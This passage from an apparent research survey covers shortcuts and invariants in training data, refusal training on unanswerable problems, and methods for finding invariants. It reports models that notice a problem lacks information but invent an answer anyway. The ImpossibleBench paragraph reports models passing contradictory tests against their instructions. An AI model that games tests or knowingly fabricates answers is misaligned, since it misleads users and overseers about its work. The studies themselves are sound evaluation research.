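These results support an alternative to the idea that models never learned to check. Models may be able to detect that a problem has no answer, but give one anyway because training rewarded answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues for this explanation in models that reason at length before they reply. *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in small models. When a problem was missing a value, the models often wrote early on that they needed it, then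 assumed one and continued. Nearly half of the text came after the first sign of doubt.

In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) looked for the same gap inside six open models. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions in English, French and Greek. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to predict whether the problem was solvable, then measured how often this prediction agreed with the verdict in the model's written reasoning.

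On unsolvable problems in English, the two agreed only 27% of the time for Gemma 4 31B, but 76% of the time when the prompt allowed the model to declare a problem unsolvable. With that change, agreement rose from 51% to 80% for Qwen3-30B, but only from 40% to 51% for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The models solved more problems in English than in Greek, yet the new prompt improved agreement least in English. Heavier training on answerable English problems might explain this, but the evidence is slight because the differences between languages were mostly small and had no consistent order under the ordinary prompt.

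The classifier shows that the model contains information about solvability but, as with the robot models, this doesn't mean that the model uses it. Since the unsolvable problems are edited versions of solvable ones, the classifier may also have partly learned to recognise traces of the editing.

The rival explanation, that models detect flaws but are reluctant to report them, doesn't account for every failure either. Yang and Wang also tested the models on 20 pairs of more standard problems. The seven models that did best on the harder problems missed a total of 43 flaws in the more standard ones, and in 25 of those cases the reply showed no sign of a check. So even strong models sometimes fail to detect a flaw at all.

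The two explanations are also partly compatible. A reward for answering is harmless as long as every problem has an answer, so the invariant lets developers use such a reward without noticing its effect. But the explanations differ about what training damages. Applying the classifier to the same model before and after training on only answerable problems could test this. If the classifier stayed accurate while refusals fell, training would have changed mainly what the model outputs. None of these studies made that comparison.

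### Missing facts and invented ones

A model that notices when a problem lacks information may still accept an unsupported statement that supplies it. Madiraju took grade-school arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset and added to each question a statement that the problem did not support. One problem never mentioned a price. When Madiraju added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem gave no financial information. When Madiraju instead added that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

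Madiraju ran 150 such comparisons in each of two settings on four open models. In every case, the models objected less often when they could calculate with the added statement. For the largest, Gemma 4 26B, objections fell from 91% to 79% when the statement concerned a person in the problem, and the share of replies that gave an answer rose from 23% to 49%.

The added facts were unsupported, but nothing in the problems showed they were false. Someone who asks a question can usually stipulate a price, so $42 is a fair answer to the question as asked. Another of Madiraju's tests avoids this difficulty, though it covers only one small model. Madiraju either deleted an intermediate result from a chain of calculations or replaced it with a wrong one. When the change came late in the chain, the model recovered the correct final answer 98% of the time after a deletion but only 34% of the time after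 a replacement.

This matters for training as well as for testing. Qiu and colleagues made their incomplete problems by removing a sentence that contained a number, so every one of them lacks a numerical fact, which is a new invariant. A model trained on these problems could learn to refuse whenever it lacks a number it needs and still answer problems that contain a contradiction.

### What training does to refusals

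Experiments that change the training data give more direct evidence about the invariant. Shi and colleagues trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. When all the training problems were answerable, refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

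The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals on those.

| Model | Unanswerable problems refused: trained on answerable only | Unanswerable problems refused: 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy: trained on answerable only | GSM8K accuracy: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
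| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable, or about 400 problems, had little effect on any of the models, whereas moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved CoinRun agents. The smallest model needed 30%, at which it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions. Its accuracy on answerable problems held up, so it had learned to distinguish many unanswerable problems from answerable ones, and 10% had been too weak a signal for it.

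Larger shares of unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on answerable ones. At 50%, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems was 25%, compared with 36% when it trained on no unanswerable ones. The formula for the two rewards may explain the drop. If half the problems have no answer, a model that can't tell which ones gets the most reward by refusing everything. At 10%, it should refuse only problems that it expects to get right less than about one time in nine.

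Shi and colleagues also report that the training carried over to factual questions with no known answer, where Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. But all of their answerable test sets were mathematical or scientific, and a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score just as well. Ruling this out would require a matching set of factual questions that do have answers.

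Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, repeated the comparison with newer models and a finer reward. For a problem with a missing fact, the model earned 1.0 for asking for the fact, 0.6 for giving a formula that contained the unknown and 0.3 for declining to answer. It lost 0.3 for an answer based on a stated assumption and 1.0 for one based on a silent invention. About 30% of the training problems had a missing fact. The team scored the models on 274 new incomplete problems, with GPT-5 judging the replies. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

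| Training | Score on incomplete problems | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7% |
| Answerable problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Some unanswerable, reward for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Some incomplete, finer reward | 51.7 | 91.5% |

Training only on answerable problems made the model much better at ordinary arithmetic but much worse at recognising when a fact was missing. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen that version. Most of the improvement in the score came from including unanswerable problems, and the finer reward added a little. The finer reward used the same categories as the scoring, which gives that method some advantage.

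Qiu and colleagues trained small models on equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems. A model that correctly reported missing information earned a reward, and the training program supplied the missing fact so the model could finish the problem. The reward shrank the longer the model took to ask, and there was a penalty for asking when nothing was missing. Training raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-1.5B detected missing information from 4.6% to 90.8%, while a warning in the untrained model's prompt raised it to 45.7%. For the newer Qwen3-1.7B, the warning alone raised detection from 52.6% to 88.9%, and training raised it to 96.5%. The newer model could therefore already detect most of the gaps before this training and had less to learn than the older one.

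### Recognising an impossible puzzle by searching

The way a model searches for a solution can also teach it to report that a puzzle is impossible. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained a language model on complete search trees for the Game of 24. At each step the model lists several possible moves and marks each one as promising, a dead end or a solution. A separate copy of the model then continues each promising branch. If every branch ends without a solution, the search stops.

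The model recognised 97 of 100 impossible puzzles. It also solved every solvable puzzle in the test, so its success did not come from calling too many puzzles impossible. Models trained on a single correct solution, or by reinforcement learning, recognised none of the impossible puzzles and invented solutions instead.

Even if every training puzzle had a solution, the search trees also contained positions that could not lead to 24. The invariant therefore held for whole puzzles but not for the smaller problems inside them, so the model got practice at recognising failure. This can't be the full explanation, because another model trained on the same kind of search, written out as one long text, recognised no impossible puzzles either. It stopped without an answer on three, but only because its text had grown too long. Following each branch separately seems to have mattered too. The method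 suits puzzles with few possible moves, and it would be much harder to apply to a problem with a missing fact, which has no complete list of moves to try.

### Missing options and contradictory tests

Multiple-choice exams have a related invariant, that the right option is always on the list. A model can then choose the option that fits best without deciding whether any of them is right. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 66% to 9%, well below guessing, and o3-mini's fell from 89% to 65%. The researchers note that exams often include this option but seldom make it the right one, so the models may also have learned to avoid the phrase. The replacement can also produce flawed questions. In a medical study described in The Decoder's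 *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a clinical expert accepted only 68 of 100 altered questions. Results for newer models depend heavily on the wrong options. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists of random wrong options, but for only 7% to 37% of lists from a legal data set. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that when the right option was missing and the instructions allowed "none", eleven models still picked an option between 12% and 97.5% of the time.

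In coding tasks, the corresponding invariant is that the tests agree with the written specification. A model then earns the same reward for writing what the specification describes as for writing whatever passes the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated the two behaviors by changing the expected result of one test or by adding a test that contradicted another. They told the models to follow the specification and to stop if the tests were wrong, so passing meant breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic software tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short programming problems with one changed result. The wording of the prompt mattered as much here as in the engineering study. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict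 ones. When the models could flag a task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate on the realistic tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

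## Finding invariants nobody wrote down

In most of the cases so far, researchers had built the invariant into the data themselves or worked it out after a model failed. A developer with a new data set and no failure to explain has to search for invariants. The earlier cases can be used to test a search method, which should be able to find the coin's fixed position, or the robots' single instruction per scene, without training a model first.

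### Reading how the data came about

A data set can't contain anything that the process behind it rules out. A developer can therefore list the ways inputs might vary in real use, then check whether the code, collection protocol or filters that produced the data rule out each one. In the code, the developer can look for constants and for values that the program computes from other values. In the protocol, the developer can look for whatever the staff kept the same from one recording to the next. For a filter, the developer can ask what all the surviving examples have in common.

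In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) ran into an invariant that this check would have caught. They generated diagrams of five lettered, coloured shapes joined by arrows, then trained a simple classifier to predict the colour of shape A from a vision-language model's internal activity at single patches of the diagram. Every training diagram contained an A. In pilot runs the classifier was nearly perfect on some patches because it gave a colour found in the patch, whether or not that colour belonged to A. The team fixed this by adding an equal number of diagrams with no A, for which the right answer was that A was missing. They noticed the shortcut from the classifier's results, but the rules for generating the diagrams already implied it.

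Reading how the data is generated only helps with properties that someone thinks to list. It also works badly when no rule produces the pattern. For example, KataGo's code allows large rings of stones, which are rare only because of how the program plays. A finite sample can also have regularities that its generator doesn't guarantee, and these show up only in the data.

### Withholding part of the input

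A developer can search for invariants with a partial-input baseline by training a model without a part of the input that the task should require, then comparing its score with the score expected from guessing.

The best-known early use was in natural language inference. A model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough, but in 2018 two teams trained classifiers on only the hypothesis, and these were far more accurate than always giving the most common answer. One team then used its classifier to divide test sets into an easy part and a hard part.

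*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and applies the method to questions about images and videos. Developers often check such benchmarks by asking a finished model the questions without the pictures. This shows what the model can already guess, but not what it could learn from patterns in the questions. Brown and colleagues therefore split each test set into five parts, trained a language model on four and scored it on the fifth, using only the text, and repeated this until they had scored every question.

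| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.) Before training, scores on MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench were both close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the two tests looked equally sound. The difference between them appeared only after training. On MMMU, GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, but training on the text produced no gain, so that success probably comes from general knowledge rather than from patterns in the test.

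Brown and colleagues also looked for the patterns themselves. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, which is a near-invariant. A bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42 cases, which is an invariant of that test set. A model can mostly infer the answer to a question about size from the type of object, because dishwashers, for instance, barely vary in size.

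A model that has never seen the test can learn these patterns from training data made by the same generator. When the team fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who measured only the gain with video could easily mistake it for progress in spatial reasoning.

Multiple-choice tests allow an even simpler version, in which the model sees only the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy without the image or the question on MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question. On a copy of the MMLU exam with questions and options written by a language model, accuracy without the question was 61%, much higher than on the original. Results from a single model are somewhat noisy, so *BenchMarker* (2026),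 a toolkit for finding flawed questions, uses a majority vote of three models.

A high score on partial input shows that a shortcut exists, but, as with the robot policies, it doesn't show that a model with the full input uses it. With strong language models, a high score may not even show that a shortcut exists. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on three exams, giving them only the answer options. All of them beat guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a school science exam.

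Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some relied on superficial cues. In one case, the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. This was the right answer to the hidden question, which asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model picked the bottle.

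In other explanations, the model inferred the missing question and answered that. On the science exam, the inferred question matched the real one in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly, but in only 9% of those where it answered incorrectly. Reconstructing a question takes knowledge of the subject, which is what the exam is supposed to test. The explanations may not fully reflect how the models chose their answers, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. Even so, a score obtained without the question is hard to interpret unless someone also examines how the model reached its answers.

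Partial-input baselines can't detect a shortcut that needs the whole input. Equal-Count requires counting every bracket, so a network given only half of each string would do badly at it, and the bracket data would appear sound.

### Searching for combinations that hardly vary

The invariant in the flight records links three columns that each look ordinary on their own. Fariha and colleagues designed a method that automatically finds such relationships, which they call *conformance constraints*. Each constraint sets limits on a weighted sum of columns, and almost all the training rows obey those limits.

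The method builds on principal component analysis, which replaces the columns of a table with weighted sums of them that are uncorrelated with one another. Analysts normally use it to summarise data, so they keep the sums that vary most and discard the rest. Fariha and colleagues give the most weight to the sums that vary least, because a sum that hardly changes over millions of rows is close to an invariant. The procedure has four steps:

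1. Drop every column that isn't numeric and add a column of 1s, which allows for relationships that include a constant.
2. Call the resulting table D and compute the eigenvectors of DᵀD. Each one supplies a weight for every column.
3. Discard the weight for the column of 1s and rescale the others. Then calculate the weighted sum for every training row, along with its mean μ and standard deviation σ.
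4. Set the limits for new rows at μ − 4σ and μ + 4σ.

Suppose the training rows are (1, 1.1), (2, 1.7) and (3, 3.2). A new row (0, 4) passes if we set limits for each column separately, because neither 0 nor 4 is far from the values in its column. But the difference between the columns is never more than 0.3 in training, and here it is 4.

The *violation score* measures how far a row falls outside the limits. If d is its distance beyond the nearer limit, or zero if it lies within them, the score is

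1 − exp(−d/σ).

The score for the whole row is a weighted average over all the sums, and those with a small σ count for more.

For the four daytime flights in the first section's table, arrival minus departure minus duration is 0, −5, 5 and −2. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is √(53/4), or about 3.6, so the limits are about −15 and 14. The overnight flight's value of −1438 is about 395 standard deviations from the mean, so its score is 1 − exp(−391), or effectively 1. A flight whose times disagreed by 18 minutes would score about 0.66.

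In the full data, which also included the distance flown, the method found a less readable combination:

0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance ≈ 0.

This is a weighted sum of two simple relationships. The first is the familiar link between the three times, and the second is that duration is about 0.12 minutes per mile, because airliners average roughly 500 miles per hour. The weights are 0.7 for the first and 0.56 for the second. The algorithm can therefore flag the right flights without a plain explanation of what is wrong with them.

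Some invariants hold only within groups, so Fariha and colleagues split the data by each non-numeric column with at most 50 different values and look for constraints in each part. In one test with their motion-sensor data, each of 15 people did a single activity in the training set. They then switched people to a different activity one at a time. The violation score rose with each switch because the method had learned which activity each person did. A comparison method that looked only at all 15 people together missed the change.

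### How well violations predict a model's errors

The violation score averaged 0.02% for both the training flights and new daytime flights, and 27.68% for overnight flights. The delay predictor's error was also four times as large on overnight flights. A mixture of daytime and overnight flights fell in between on both measures. The overnight average is well below 100%, presumably because an overnight flight breaks only some of the constraints.

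In the motion-sensor experiment, the team trained a classifier on people at rest, then tested it on data with more and more walking and running. The average violation and the drop in accuracy had a correlation of 0.99, but almost any score that is higher for moving people would correlate about as well, because its average and the drop in accuracy would both rise roughly in proportion to the share of walking and running. The ranking of individual flights described earlier is better evidence, because all the worst violations came with large errors.

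Surprisingly, the method predicts a model's errors without using the labels or the model. To justify this, Fariha and colleagues call an input *unsafe* if two rules the model could have learned agree on all the training data but disagree on that input. They prove that some constraint would pick out exactly the unsafe inputs. Finding it would require comparing every pair of such rules, so the method uses low-variance sums as a practical substitute.

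The substitute took a few seconds on tables with up to six million rows. Its running time grows linearly with the number of rows, but with the cube of the number of columns. It also flags inputs that break a pattern the model ignores, and as implemented it finds only linear relationships between numeric columns. It would find CoinRun's invariant from a column giving the coin's distance from the right-hand wall, but not from the pixels. It would not find the invariant of the bracket strings, which is that one kind of string never occurs.

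Software engineers had a similar idea earlier. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, runs a program on test inputs, records the values of its variables and reports statements that were always true, such as "x is less than y" or "this list is sorted". Its developers call these *likely* invariants, since another input might break them. An unexpected invariant may reveal a gap in the tests, just as a constraint on the flight records reveals that overnight flights are missing.

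### Training models to disagree

The methods so far examine the data. Another approach is to train several models that fit the data equally well and look for inputs on which they give different answers. A person can then inspect those inputs to work out what the models have learned.

The simplest version changes only the random seed. This would have worked for the bracket strings, where networks trained on the same data gave opposite answers to the same probes. But models that share an inductive bias often learn the same shortcut, and then comparing them doesn't expose it.

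Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis that forces the models apart. It uses one neural network with several outputs, called heads, that share most of their processing. Besides the labelled training data, it needs a set of unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the model. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the usual loss of every head on the labelled data
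- λ₁ times the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabelled inputs
- λ₂ times a penalty for any head whose mix of answers on those inputs differs from the expected mix

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. The third term stops a head from achieving independence by giving every unlabelled input the same answer.

Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training photos every waterbird is in front of water and every landbird is in front of land. The unlabelled photos contain all four combinations equally often. If both heads classify these photos by the background, one head's answer reveals the other's, and the mutual information between their answers is one bit. If one head uses the bird and the other uses the background, the mutual information is zero. Rewarding disagreement directly would not work as well,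 because a head could give the opposite of the first head's answer on every unlabelled photo and still rely on the background. The mutual information would still be one bit in that case, so DivDis penalises it too.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photos like these, measuring each model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations it got wrong most often. DivDis scored 82.4%, while two separately trained models scored 34.8%. To choose between its heads, DivDis used a person's labels for 16 of the photos on which the heads disagreed most. Each training step took about twice as much computation as usual.

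Someone who only wants to find the invariant can skip the labels. In another test, each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a picture of a vehicle, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Maps of which pixels mattered to each head showed that one used the digit and the other the vehicle. A person could see this difference from a single training image on which the heads gave the same answer.

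### What the unlabelled inputs must contain

DivDis can't separate two rules that agree on all the unlabelled inputs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how often the unlabelled images kept the pairing of digit and vehicle. DivDis worked best when half of them did. D-BAT, a related method that trains a second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled input, worked best when none did. Away from its best setting, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. As the share of images that keep the pairing approaches 100%, the accuracy of both methods must fall to chance. Using more than two models didn't meaningfully improve the results.

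This restriction is serious because a developer who doesn't know the invariant can't easily tell whether the unlabelled inputs break it. Random strings would work for the brackets, but a robotics team whose unlabelled images all come from its own demonstrations may have none that break the invariant. Without suitable inputs, a developer has to look inside the model instead, as Li and colleagues did when they used attention patterns to predict which bracket rule a network followed.

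A later method, ACE, requires less of the unlabelled inputs. Armstrong and colleagues used it to produce the two hypotheses about the coin, and *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The user sets a minimum share of the unlabelled inputs on which the heads should disagree, such as 10%. At each step, ACE selects that share of the inputs, taking those on which the heads are closest to disagreeing. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on these inputs but does not train them to disagree on the rest.

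Across six data sets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did better than DivDis and D-BAT when a tenth of the unlabelled inputs broke the invariant. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when at least half of the inputs broke it, but badly when the true share was lower. On a version of the bird photos whose training set included some exceptions, one of ACE's heads identified the bird in 92.8% of cases and the other identified the background in 90.7%. For DivDis, the figures were 91.0% and 72.9%. A head that tracks the background accurately makes it easier for a person to see what the shortcut is.

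Daniels and colleagues caution that the heads may instead learn to disagree about some unrelated feature. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that minimising the losses commonly used to produce disagreement, including D-BAT's, is not guaranteed to yield the models that disagree most. If a search using these losses finds no disagreement, that is therefore only weak evidence that the data fit a single rule.

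Newer methods produce the competing models differently. *REALITrees* (2026) lists every decision tree that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, then uses these trees as a committee to find the inputs on which they disagree. This removes the randomness but works only for models simple enough to list. *DIVERSE* avoids retraining by adding small adjustable layers to a trained neural network and searching for settings that keep its accuracy but change its individual predictions. It found several such variants for each of three small-image datasets, including chest X-rays.

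### Asking language models to audit the data

Language models can read a data set and the code behind it much faster than people can. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find mistakes in benchmarks for AI agents. Its system, BenchGuard, prompts a model to find inconsistencies between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software set-up. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the scoring script looked for a drug's ordinary name.

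The best test of BenchGuard used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently found 24 problems. Five models, all from early 2026 or before, together identified 20 of them for under $15 in total. They also flagged other problems, but the team did not establish how many of those were real. On another benchmark, the people who wrote the tasks confirmed 12 defects that several rounds of human review had missed.

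*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an audit of a much larger collection, the Slovak part of a web page data set. A language-model agent searched it for groups of pages that were junk or not in Slovak, for $2.21 to $2.84 a run. A native speaker confirmed its findings, and the agent also produced tests that can run without a model. But the same model found more valid patterns per run when it just read a well-chosen sample of pages. Nobody knows what share of the bad pages either approach caught.

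These results are encouraging for finding defects, but an invariant can't be found by checking examples one at a time. A CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end has nothing wrong with it, unlike a scoring script that contradicts its instructions. The problem appears only when someone compares many levels and notices that the coin is always at that end. *SPELUNKA* (2026) comes closer to finding invariants. It uses captioning models to name the things in many images, then counts which of them appear together, so it can find associations that nobody thought to look for. Its results depend on the quality of the captions, and a person still has to decide which associations matter.

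Researchers could test this more directly by planting known invariants in otherwise varied data sets and counting how many an auditor reports. Xie and Alanwar's coloured squares, which revealed a robot's task, would be a suitable example.

### Comparing the methods

No single method would have found all the invariants in the earlier sections. Withholding the instruction exposes the robots' shortcut in most LIBERO suites, but a bracket string has no obvious part to withhold. The absence of non-binders from the protein archive is easiest to notice by asking how a structure gets into it. Looking for disagreement on those proteins would require inputs the archive doesn't contain, such as proteins with altered pockets.

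| Method | Access needed | Reported cost | Kind of invariant found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the process | Generator code, collection protocol and filters | Staff time | Anything the process rules out, if someone thinks to check it |
| Partial-input baseline | Labelled examples | 36 minutes on one graphics processor for 5,130 questions | One part of the input gives away the answer |
| Conformance constraints | Inputs in numeric columns, without labels or a model | Seconds for six million rows | A weighted sum of columns that hardly varies |
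| Disagreement search (DivDis) | Labelled examples, plus unlabelled inputs that break the invariant | About twice the computation of ordinary training | Two features that predict the label equally well |
| Language-model audit | Examples and, ideally, the code behind them | $2 to $3 per run on a web corpus, under $15 for 50 benchmark tasks | Mostly defects so far, with invariants largely untested |

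Reading the process and computing conformance constraints take little work and can come before any training. Disagreement search takes more work, but it is the only method in the table that directly produces inputs on which the competing rules give different answers.

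## Building a probe and reading its result

Finding an invariant shows that a model could have learned a shortcut. To learn whether it did, a developer needs a constraint-violating probe, and a good one meets four conditions:

- It breaks the invariant.
- It changes as little else as possible.
- Something other than the model and its training data fixes the intended answer.
- The shortcut gives a different answer, which the tester writes down before running the test.

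A probe can break the invariant and still get the same answer from the shortcut as from the intended solution. Suppose the shortcut is f + hc, as before, where f is the intended solution. The probe makes c non-zero, but the two still agree on any input where h is zero. This happened in CoinRun whenever a moved coin lay on the agent's usual route.

Writing down the answer the shortcut would produce matters because a low score can have many causes. Robots with two different shortcuts closed the gripper in the same wrong place, and it took a second test to tell the shortcuts apart. The tester should also keep every individual answer, since an average would have hidden that some bracket networks judged each probe by its first symbol.

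### Adding a leg to an animal

The companies behind most large models do not publish their training data, so a tester can't check whether a pattern holds throughout. Sometimes the tester can safely guess that it does from facts about the world. For example, nearly every dog or lion in a photograph has four legs, and nearly every bird has two. This pattern is a near-invariant, because photographs of injured animals occasionally break it. A model asked how many legs an animal has can count them, or it can recognise the animal and recall the usual number.

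To separate these two methods, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, had an image generator draw familiar animals from the side and then add a leg to each one. They checked the results by hand and kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, each at three resolutions, for a total of 273 images. The questions were "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", neither of which names the species.

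This probe meets the four conditions fairly well. The extra leg breaks the pattern but leaves most of the picture unchanged. Anyone can check the intended answer by looking, and the shortcut predicts a specific wrong answer, two legs for a bird and four for a mammal.

The team tested five leading models of the time. On 66 unaltered images from this and five related tasks, every model answered every question correctly. The results for the altered animals were very different:

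| Model | Correct count | Usual number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 79.7% |
| o3 | 0.9% | 93.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 97.3% |
| Average | 2.1% | 94.1% |

The usual number therefore made up about 96% of the wrong answers. GPT-5, which the team tested later, counted correctly 4.8% of the time.

Asking the models to look carefully hardly helped. Vo and colleagues tried two such prompts on all seven of their tasks, which also included altered logos, flags and chessboards. Average accuracy was 17.1% with the ordinary prompt, 18.9% when the models were told to rely only on what was visible, and 19.8% when they were asked in a second message to double-check. On the animals alone, telling the models to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.8%.

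Newer models show the same weakness on a different set of images. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 matched pairs of pictures in which the altered copy has an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels or a gecko with one leg. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, mostly with written reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

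The rise from 2% to about 50% does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the newer test covers many more kinds of object and gives four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. Switching on written reasoning in four of the models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. Stronger models now exist and may do better.

Results from Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that the models often don't count at all in ordinary pictures. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% with two parts to count to 20% with seven or more, as expected if larger numbers are harder to count. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not decline in this way.

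### Whether there is a right answer outside the training data

One can object that these answers are not errors, because if two rules fit the training data equally well, the data don't determine which rule's answer to a probe is right. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that even unlimited data from the training source could not single out one model.

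One example is a language of strings such as aabb, which all obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa already breaks the order rule, which raises the question of whether a trained model should still balance the counts by adding two b's.

Training does not answer that question. Let p(s) be the probability that a training string begins with the prompt s, and let D(s) measure how far the model's continuations of s differ from the true ones. The contribution of those continuations to the model's excess loss, compared with a perfect model, is

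p(s) × D(s).

No training string begins with abaa, so p(s) is zero and the term is zero whatever the model outputs. If the prompt were very rare instead, as with a near-invariant, the term would be tiny but not zero.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on this language and gave it prompts of eight symbols that broke the order rule. The model balanced the counts in 43.7% of its completions, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained model almost never did. They then trained two more versions with extra examples of rule-breaking prompts, one with helpful continuations and one with harmful ones. All three versions reached the same loss on ordinary test strings, but they differed widely in how often they balanced the counts after a rule-breaking prompt.

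*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to five architectures and six languages, each defined by two rules. Transformers did best on the four languages that require matching counts or pairing brackets, including the one with a's and b's. LSTMs and Mamba, which keep a running memory, did best on the two simpler languages, where the model has to keep the number of a's even.

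The table shows results for one of those simpler languages. Its strings begin with b and contain an even number of a's, and the probes begin with a. The percentages show how often the completed string had an even number of a's.

| Architecture | Test loss | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that break the first-letter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.276 | 93% | 86% |
| Mamba | 0.274 | 63% | 59% |
| Transformer | 0.277 | 39% | 45% |
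| Linear model | 4.553 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance | – | 50% | 50% |

The LSTM, Mamba and the transformer have almost the same test loss but behave very differently. But the transformer did badly even on ordinary prompts, so its score on broken prompts is weak evidence of how it extends a rule it has learned. Its results also varied greatly across the five training runs. These small models from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, but the mathematical argument does not depend on their size or age.

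The argument is correct about what the data can determine, but some answers to a probe are still better than others because the designers' intentions set the standard. Even for ordinary inputs, a training label is right because it records what the designers wanted. They can also want particular answers for inputs that the training set leaves out. Someone who asks how many legs the animal in a picture has wants the number shown, so "four" is wrong for a five-legged dog.

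A developer's intentions don't cover every input, though. Someone building a model of strings like aabb may not care what it writes after abaa, and if they don't, calling its unbalanced completions failures is arbitrary. So the tester needs to decide on the intended answer before the test and be able to justify it by the model's purpose.

Mészáros and colleagues propose another standard, that a rational model should extend the simplest explanation that fits its training data. They found some sign that transformers do this. On the language with a's and b's, a transformer first learned a larger set of strings that obeyed the easier rule, then narrowed it down. But judging correctness by simplicity would often favour the wrong rule. Equal-Count is easier to state than Nested, but a programmer checking brackets in code needs Nested.

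### Ruling out other explanations

A model can fail a probe for at least four reasons other than having learned the shortcut, and each requires a different control.

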